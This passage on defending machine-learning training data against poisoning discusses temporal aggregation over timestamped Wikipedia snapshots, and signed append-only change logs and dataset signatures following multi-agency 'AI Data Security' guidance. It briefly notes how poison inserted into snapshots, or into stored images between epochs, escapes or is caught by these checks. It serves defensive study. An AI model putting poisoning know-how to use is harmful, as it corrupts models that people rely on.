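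Temporal aggregation is well suited to defending against this kind of attack, because Wikipedia records the exact time of every edit and poison in one snapshot has a short duration. An attacker who wanted a longer duration would have to make new edits before many successive snapshots.

Developers can also keep reliable dates for their own data. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and agencies in three other countries, recommends keeping a signed log of data changes that people can add to but not delete from. It also recommends that developers sign datasets on arrival and that anyone who revises the data sign the new version. If the training program checked these signatures before each epoch, it would detect changes secretly made to stored images between epochs, as in the iris recognition experiment. The check would not detect poison that was already in the data when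 it arrived.
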